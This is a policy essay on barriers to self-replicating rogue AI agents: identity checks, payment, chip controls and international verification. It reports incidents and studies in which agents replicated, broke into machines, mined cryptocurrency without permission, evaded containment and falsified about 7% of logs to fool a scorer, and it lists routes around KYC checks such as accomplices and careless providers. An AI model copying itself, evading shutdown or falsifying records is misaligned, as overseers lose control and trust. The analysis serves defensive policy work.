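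The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later scores on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 had an average success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. They were still better at obtaining money and compute than at installing copies and keeping them running, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. These averages don't show how any model did on the identity (KYC) check. A model that always succeeded at seven of the 11 families and never at the other four would average 64%, so a model could score above 60% without ever passing that check.

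The institute appears to have published no RepliBench scores for models released in 2026. Evidence about newer models comes from narrower tests and from incidents.

### A trial on Apple's app store

*RepliBench* used simulated companies, but in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers had an agent publish an app on Apple's real App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a simple breathing-exercise app, drafted and posted a privacy policy, filled in the review forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

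The researchers had given the agent a developer account, so it never had to prove who it was. People still had to step in five times, partly because Apple's software blocks programs from operating the window where a user confirms a login. The agent's own mistakes caused only one intervention, when it couldn't find login details that the researchers had supplied.

A trial with one app can't show how often Apple would catch an agent. But it suggests that a check requiring somebody to act on a physical device is harder for an agent to pass than a review of its work. A cloud company could add a similar device check fairly cheaply. The researchers also warn that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent data when it could have asked for help, which would be a concern if an agent were filling in an identity form.

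### Getting compute without buying it

An agent that breaks into a machine avoids identity and payment checks. Palisade Research's break-in experiment of May 2026 is the best measure of how fast this ability has grown. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in around 5% according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, or 6% according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% in the same period. This is substantial progress, because installing copies was one of the steps at which models had struggled in *RepliBench*.

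The researchers had planted four kinds of flaw, and the commercial models installed Qwen rather than themselves. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can launch a weaker model on an undefended machine.

Security specialists who spoke to Live Science thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. The Qwen file in one of Palisade's tests was about 119 GB, which takes 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. That might well stand out in an ordinary office. Data centres full of AI chips have the machines that suit an agent best, and the transfer would be less conspicuous there because customers download models all the time.

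Live Science also mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing power into money without an employer or bank checking who earns it. An agent with stolen compute could in principle get past the payment barrier this way, though mining on a few machines might earn very little.

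In earlier tests at Fudan University in Shanghai, researchers told AI systems to copy themselves to a device they already had access to, so no break-in was needed. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 32 systems tested succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. A critic of the group's previous tests had called the task rather trivial, because it took only about 30 steps of the kind of computer work that language models do well.

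Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that the ability to replicate is a poor guide to the risk. They put models in charge of an online service that needed extra copies to handle its traffic. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in all ten trials, but only Qwen made more than the service needed, and it did so every time. When the researchers forbade the models to use the cluster's resources, the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini made copies fell from 90% to 20%. Qwen3-32B, running without its reasoning mode, still made copies in 90% of trials.

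So an instruction restrains some models but hardly affects others. Neither study required the agent to pass an identity check, pay a bill or get past an owner trying to keep it out. The studies are good evidence that an agent that already has access can copy itself easily, but they didn't test how hard it is to get access.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face tested access controls that nobody had weakened for an experiment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

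According to OpenAI, the agents used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which are programs that process data for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories. They didn't buy any of this access. They also worked from inside an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was already running. Modal said its own platform had not been breached. A KYC check on the customer would not have stopped this, because the customer was genuine.

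This is a real case of agents using compute under a paying customer's name, the situation that data-centre operators find hardest to detect. It is not a case of autonomous replication. Nobody appears to have reported that the agents copied a model's weights to outside machines. Their models kept running at OpenAI, so the company could end the episode by shutting down the work and locking away the weights. OpenAI thought it had shut down the whole family of models by 23 July, but it found another version running on 29 July.

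OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff took the system offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and another way onto the internet. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after they first ran a command there. At the three-day doubling time used earlier, one copy would become eight in nine days.

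The investigators also found that, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record to show one command when a different one had run. The examples were small, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. Still, an operator that wants to account for every job on its machines shouldn't rely on logs that agents can edit. Power readings or records on a separate system would be safer.

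Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* in August 2026 that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert deployment inside an AI company within six months. If she is right, the danger will first appear on developers' own machines, where checks on customers don't apply. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe, but nobody can enforce those safeguards on an open-weight model running on a stolen machine.

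### Paying without a name

An agent with money in a cryptocurrency wallet might be able to rent compute without forging anything. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, some companies accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models, and some accept it for cloud computing. But a company that accepts cryptocurrency can still check identity, and the paper doesn't count how many do.

The agent must also earn enough. The paper treats an agent as self-funding when

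expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + cost of failed attempts

In 2025, there was little evidence that agents could earn enough to pay for their own computing. On a benchmark of real freelance projects, one of the best agents completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. The paper also cites one man's report that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The developer of one model puts its running cost at around $1 an hour, or $168 a week, which would have left that agent $32 for everything else. Renting two H100 chips would have cost $840–1,340 a week. Models have improved greatly since then, so income is probably a weaker barrier now, but one man's report is too little evidence to estimate how much weaker.

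Control by cloud companies and governments could eliminate self-copying agents, although *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that it affects "prevalence, not existence". The paper's own condition for survival is that agents start new copies faster than people take them down (*b* > *r* in the growth model). If controls push *b* below *r*, the population shrinks to nothing unless somebody launches the agent again.

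*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, notes that know-your-customer (KYC) and anti-money-laundering rules assume a human account holder. When an agent controls a wallet, it isn't clear whether the customer is the person who deployed the agent or the company that provides the model. One option in the survey is to make the company that runs the platform responsible for checking all the agents on it, which would give regulators a company to fine.

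*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents their own wallets, and identities independent of any human operator. If businesses adopted this, an agent with no owner would be an ordinary customer, so a cloud company could no longer treat the lack of an owner as a warning sign.

### People who help

People have several reasons to help an agent keep running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that some developers will do it for profit, because an agent that doesn't depend on any one website is harder to shut down and so keeps earning money. Others might release one as an experiment, the way Bitcoin's creators released their software.

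How the developer takes a share of the money affects how easily investigators can stop the copies. If all the copies use one wallet, the developer can cut off their money by emptying it, and a court could order him to. According to the paper, arrangements that pay the developer are likely to come first. An agent released with its own wallet gives investigators much less to follow, and its developer may be unable to stop it even if he wants to.

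An agent can also hire someone online to run a small errand, and that person may never learn that the client is a program. The paper mentions RentaHuman, a website through which agents already pay people to do physical tasks. The threat of prosecution would deter a developer who knows what he has built, but not someone who doesn't know they are helping an agent. A clear warning when that person lends their name or face to an account might work better.

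Nobody knows how many people would knowingly help a rogue agent, or how much they would charge. The answers matter more to the case for identity checks than how well agents can forge documents, because an accomplice's documents are real.

### Why checking once isn't enough

A check at sign-up can't establish who will be using the account a month later, even if the account is never sold or stolen. A student might rent a machine under his own name, set up an agent that earns money, and then lose interest. The agent would keep paying the rent and the account would otherwise be unchanged, but nobody would be responsible for it any more.

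*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a broader procedure called Know Your Agent. A company would establish who is behind an agent, what the agent can do, what it may spend, which instructions led to its actions, and who can stop it. The company would keep monitoring after approval, because an agent may later change its tools or model. Asking who can stop the agent is probably the most useful part. If the company asked every month and required a reply from a person, it would catch the student's abandoned agent.

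Refusing an agent at sign-up may also only send it to another company. If 80% of cloud companies would refuse an agent and it applies to companies at random, it needs five applications on average. If each takes an hour, the four refusals add four hours to a copying cycle that already takes three days, a delay of less than 6%. The check would achieve much more if the remaining 20% of companies had few machines to rent, because agents would then run out of places to run their copies.

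Weak checks can catch many rogue agents if companies repeat them. A sign-up check that stops 80% of rogue agents leaves the other 20% running indefinitely. A weekly review that finds one in five of the remaining rogue accounts leaves about 11% after ten weeks (0.8¹⁰), as long as the same accounts don't escape every review for the same reason.

### Identity rules for companies, banks and phones

Other industries have checked their customers' identities for decades, with mixed results at best. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies anonymously. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that register companies for clients, and international standards called for these firms to identify their customers. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification,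 and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents.

At that rate, an applicant who got replies from ten firms would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that asked for nothing (1 − 0.78¹⁰). The researchers needed no forged papers and only had to keep emailing firms, which an agent can also do. The study also tested how firms behave when they don't know they're being tested, which simulations like *RepliBench* can't do.

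Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the authorities intercept about 0.1% of criminal money, and that banks and other businesses spend over a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recover. Estimates of criminal money are very rough, and the amount seized doesn't reflect how many criminals were deterred. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a rule works because people put a lot of effort into complying with it.

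Mexico began requiring mobile phone users to register in 2009 and abandoned the scheme three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent or investigate the crimes it was aimed at. The GSMA, the phone companies' trade body, has warned that registration creates a black market in stolen and falsely registered SIM cards. Its members pay for registration, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is plausible. Enforcement can also fail on a large scale. In 2015, Nigeria's regulator fined the phone company MTN $5.2 billion for not disconnecting about five million improperly registered lines.

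Criminals have faces, and many have genuine papers, so they can pass checks that would stop an agent working alone. In this respect, these results overstate how easily agents would get past checks. But an agent can apply to hundreds of companies in an afternoon. The lesson about displacement probably carries over best, because an agent that can't open an account in its own name can do what a criminal would do, which is use somebody else's name, find a careless company, or steal.

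Even when registration doesn't prevent a crime, it may be worthwhile if it lets police trace a phone number afterwards. A cloud company gets a similar benefit when it traces one rogue account to a dozen others, and this depends much less on blocking every agent at sign-up.

### Which checks have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence concerns access controls. In a real intrusion and in a controlled experiment, agents got into machines without having an account or paying. The intrusion was against a technology company with its own security staff, so most schools and small businesses would probably do no better.

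The next barrier is finding agents and shutting them down. OpenAI eventually stopped its agents, and METR concluded in an early 2026 assessment that an active investigation could defeat a rogue deployment. But both cases involved a developer switching off models on machines it controlled. The only precedents for removing an agent from other people's machines are botnet takedowns, in which no copy could plan its own recovery.

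One test has directly measured whether AI models can pass identity checks. All seven models failed, but they dated from 2025, the know-your-customer (KYC) system was simple and simulated, and the testers expected the result to go out of date. The shell-company study is better evidence about the firms that do the checking, and it suggests that many of them would not have asked for an identity card, so an agent would not have needed a forged one. Evidence about payment checks is weaker still, consisting mostly of arguments and a few anecdotes about income. No published trial seems to have tested agents against personhood credentials or chip licences.

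The most useful experiment not yet done is a realistic trial of identity checks against current models. An organisation like the UK AI Security Institute could run it with cloud companies, banks and verification firms that agree to take part, using harmless test accounts. Staff handling applications shouldn't know which ones are tests. Some agents would work alone, while others would have a budget to hire volunteers who knew about the experiment. Honest customers would go through the same checks, so the researchers could also measure how many real people each company turned away.

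The trial would have to be fairly large. If a company stopped all of ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it stopped all of 300, that limit would fall to about 1%. The researchers should also record what each successful account cost and how many days passed before the company closed it, because an agent that loses its account within two days may not have time to make a copy.

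## Whether enough countries and companies would take part

An agent that fails one company's check can apply to another company that doesn't check, however well the first company's check works. Some barriers need more countries and companies to take part than others do.

Chip controls need the fewest participants because Nvidia designs most AI chips, although controls in its designs would not reach chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei. An agent that pays its own way needs somewhere to earn money and somewhere to rent a machine, so human verification needs complete coverage of only one of these kinds of service. If every cloud company required proof that its customers were human, it would hardly matter that half the freelance websites didn't. But if nine in ten businesses of each kind checked, an agent that could apply to all of them would still find one of each that didn't. Agents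 could avoid identity checks on rented machines in the same way, by finding a company that doesn't check.

### What 90% coverage leaves

Suppose that people around the world can rent 5 million AI chips, each about as capable as an H100, and that the companies that own 90% of them run know-your-customer (KYC) checks that no agent ever passes. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is very generous.

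If checks covered 90% of 5 million chips, 500,000 would remain unchecked. A small population of 1,000 copies, at two chips each, would need 2,000. Most of the unchecked chips will be in use by other customers, but even if only 5% are free, the agents could use 25,000. To leave fewer than 2,000 chips unchecked, the checks would have to cover more than 99.96% of capacity.

Covering 90% of chips therefore does almost nothing to stop a small population from finding chips to run on. It does limit a large one, since the 500,000 unchecked chips can run at most 250,000 copies, compared with 2.5 million if nobody checked. But ten copies that doubled every three days would take about 44 days to reach the lower limit. The rent might well stop them sooner, since a thousand copies would cost $3.6–5.8 million a month at the prices used earlier.

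Checks that cover only part of the market also narrow the search for rogue agents. In the earlier example, 10 of 100,000 rented machines ran a rogue agent, and a detector raised about 3,060 false alarms. If checks pushed all ten agents into the unchecked tenth of the market, the same detector would raise about 306 false alarms there, so one alarm in 32 would be real. Careless companies might refuse to run a detector, but websites and banks could be more suspicious of traffic from those companies, as email services already are of networks that send a lot of spam.

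### Who has the computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 large AI computing clusters. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined computing power and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and the shares may have changed since.

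If these shares are roughly right, the United States could cover three-quarters of the world's large clusters by itself. An agreement with China would bring that to about 90%, the figure in the example. The rest are spread across many countries, any of which could host an unchecked provider.

Companies can use chips located in another country. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that data centres in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East rent advanced chips to customers in China, who would need a licence to import the same chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a US think tank, cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That would add about 60% to China's computing power, which implies that its own chips are equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s.

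### The law in December 2026

US law on chips and cloud computing is mostly about China and foreign hackers, and little of it would affect an agent that rents a machine under an American name.

| Law or bill | Status | Aimed at rogue agents? | Covers domestic customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud-customer identification rule | Proposed in January 2024, not finalised | No, at foreign hackers | No |
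| US Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026; awaiting a Senate vote in July | No, at rival countries that rent chips | No |
| US Chip Security Act | Under negotiation for the annual defence bill in November 2026 | No, at smuggling | No |
| US export licences for AI chips | In force | No, at China and other rivals | Not in the United States |
| EU AI Act | In force | Partly | No, the relevant duties fall on model developers |
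| Chinese real-name rules | In force | No | Yes |

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the closest the United States has come to a KYC law for cloud companies. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau was worried about attackers who rent a server and then quickly move to another, much as a replicating agent might. But an agent with a stolen American identity would only have had to convince the company that it wasn't foreign.

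When the Bureau first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents said that malicious users were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), shared the government's goal but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no progress since. The duty to report AI training rested on an executive order that has been rescinded.

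Congress has been more interested in the remote use of chips from abroad. Export controls cover the sale of a chip but generally not remote access to it. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau regulate remote access too, but the Bureau would still have to write the rules. The House version covers foreign persons generally. IAPS describes the Senate version as narrower, covering only people and organisations tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only when they rent basic computing infrastructure. It would not cover a customer who used a managed service to train or run a model.

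A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill wouldn't require companies to look for such misuse, though those that did might also notice a rogue agent.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. According to Newsroom America, this could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a location signal from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 committee version that would give the government up to a year to impose the requirement, which would cover only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" inspections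 need not be surprise inspections, so owners might have time to move chips before inspectors arrived. In November, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) that lawmakers and advocates thought legislation on China's access to chips had become more likely to pass.

US export rules do require some customer checks, but these apply abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them as before. The exporter must certify that the buyer will screen remote users with "rigorous" KYC procedures, and must list remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule therefore requires a data centre in Shanghai that buys these chips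 to check its remote customers, but places no requirements on a data centre in Virginia.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the US government making similar demands in individual deals, such as those with countries in the Middle East. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have set such conditions for many countries at once, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent the White House a final rule to replace parts of the framework for review in February 2026, then withdrew it in March.

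The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the problem, because one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, mentions models that make copies of themselves. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. These duties could keep some weights away from agents, but they don't require cloud companies to identify their customers. The Act also presumes that a model is risky only once its training reaches 10²⁵ operations. The Qwen model that copied itself most often in Palisade's tests had 27 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model of that size trained on 36 trillion tokens would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below that threshold.

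Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required companies to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access, domain names and messaging. Large Chinese cloud companies also verify domestic customers who rent servers. These checks cover far more people than any US proposal would. They are meant to make people traceable, so, like any identity check, they are weak against an agent with a willing accomplice. A Chinese AI safety framework from September 2025 includes preventing loss of control among its principles, but it is non-binding guidance.

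### How rival states could check one another

A country that requires its cloud companies to check their customers will want to know whether other countries do the same. Two studies from July 2025 examine how governments could verify compliance with an AI agreement without trusting each other.

Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts. One country must show that its declared data centres are doing what it claims, and the other must satisfy itself that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Suppose country A declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. The checks might go as follows:

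1. Inspectors from country B count the chips.
2. Power meters and other sensors measure how hard the chips are working. The jobs that A has declared must add up to roughly the same amount of computation.
3. Devices on the network cables record data passing between chips, so that B can compare it with the declared jobs.
4. A separate data centre that both countries have inspected repeats a sample of the jobs and reports only whether the results match, so that B doesn't see A's models or data.
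5. B looks for undeclared data centres with satellite images and intelligence, and interviews A's staff or encourages them to report violations.

The fifth step could start soonest, because whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. The United States may soon have a limited whistleblower programme. Senator Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (May 2026) that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports. The network devices, the sensors and the security features inside chips are further off. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

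Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that nobody could verify rules about computation in data centres today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can spread training across many small sites. But even if governments had started work as soon as the study came out, the five years would end in mid-2030. Most of the cost trends described earlier would produce a 100-fold fall in less than five years.

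A system that could detect a computing emergency and coordinate the response would be more directly useful against rogue agents than general rules for data centres. But Harack and colleagues are less confident that it could be verified, rating it as unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years.

### Two chips among ten thousand

These methods would probably miss scattered copies. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller users. That threshold is sensible for an agreement about training frontier models, but a copy running on two chips falls far below it.

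If sensors in the 10,000-chip data centre could measure its total computation to within 1% (an invented figure), an undeclared job on 100 chips would fall within the margin of error, so 50 copies could run there without showing up in the totals. With the same margin across all 5 million rentable chips in the earlier example, 25,000 copies could hide. Network devices might also miss a copy, because a model that fits on one chip has little need to exchange data with other chips. Job accounting by the operator is better suited to finding such copies.

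Whistleblowers can report secrets that their employer is keeping, but they can't report an agent that nobody at the company has noticed.

In one respect, though, rogue agents are an easier problem than the one in these studies, which assume that a government is trying to cheat. If an agent has stolen machines in country A, A's government probably wants to find it as much as country B's does. B might then need only a promise that A's operators will look for the agent, and a way for the two countries to exchange warnings. This reasoning fails if A's government launched the agent or thinks it can use it.

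### What companies and governments gain by staying out

A cloud company could profit from rogue agents without knowing it. The 1,000 copies in the coverage example would pay millions of dollars a month in rent, and most of the damage would fall on whoever they attacked. A company that checks its customers also has to pay staff to do it, and loses some honest customers who dislike the paperwork.

A national law can remove the advantage that careless companies have over domestic competitors, but not the advantage they have over companies in other countries. Commenters on the US proposal warned that its power to restrict foreign accounts could drive customers to foreign providers. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported identifying customers but advised the Bureau not to require reports on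 AI training until allies had agreed to matching rules. This may be good advice for one country, but if every country waited for the others to agree, none would be the first to require reports.

Governments also distrust monitoring by their rivals. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which showing that it complies with an agreement may make a country less secure, because it reveals what the country's computers are doing. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, after US lawmakers had called for tracking functions. The US has given other governments reasons for caution too. IAPS describes a letter in which the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access. A government that relied on those models might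 not want the US to be able to switch off its chips as well.

### Could rivals still cooperate?

The best reason to expect cooperation is that no country benefits from an agent that nobody controls. A treaty that limits training requires each country to give up something it wants, and a country that complies while others cheat may fall behind. A country gives up much less by checking for rogue agents. It can keep building AI as fast as it likes, and it benefits from clearing agents off its own machines even if its neighbours do nothing. Baker and colleagues add that a severe shock can bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for the United States and the Soviet Union. An agent that disrupted hospitals in both the United States and China might have the same effect, although its copies would already have spread by then.

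Countries that want wide coverage also have leverage over those that don't. A small country that hopes to attract careless customers still needs AI chips, and nearly all the best chips depend on a few suppliers in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Those three countries could refuse to supply data centres that don't check their customers. US officials already set such conditions in individual deals, so they could add a duty to look for unauthorised jobs without needing a new kind of law. Restricting supply would work less well on China, which is building its own chip industry, and wouldn't affect chips that people already have.

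The most serious argument against relying on cooperation is that the benefits and harms fall on different people. A provider's home country gets the jobs and taxes, while the agents it hosts may attack companies on another continent. Some governments have tolerated criminal hackers for years as long as they attacked only foreigners, and a government could treat rogue agents the same way. The shared interest that supporters describe is real, but it is much weaker for a country that expects to host agents but not be attacked by them. A few uncooperative countries could also be enough to sustain a small population of agents. In the coverage example, countries with 1% of the rentable chips would have 50,000, enough for 25,000 copies.

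Existing US policy makes agreement with China harder. Nearly all the US measures in the table aim to keep computing power from China, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a proposal to monitor chips for rogue agents had the same purpose. The United States also does not yet require cloud companies to identify their domestic customers, which weakens its position when it asks other countries to do so.

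A much smaller agreement might avoid some of these problems. Each government could name an office that is open day and night and promise to shut down a machine within two days of receiving evidence that a rogue agent is running on it. This would not require foreign inspectors in data centres or foreign devices inside chips. The requesting country could partly check the result itself, because attacks from that machine would stop. A government might still suspect that a request was a pretext for disrupting one of its own projects, so each country would need the right to examine the evidence before acting. The agreement would also do nothing about copies that nobody had found.
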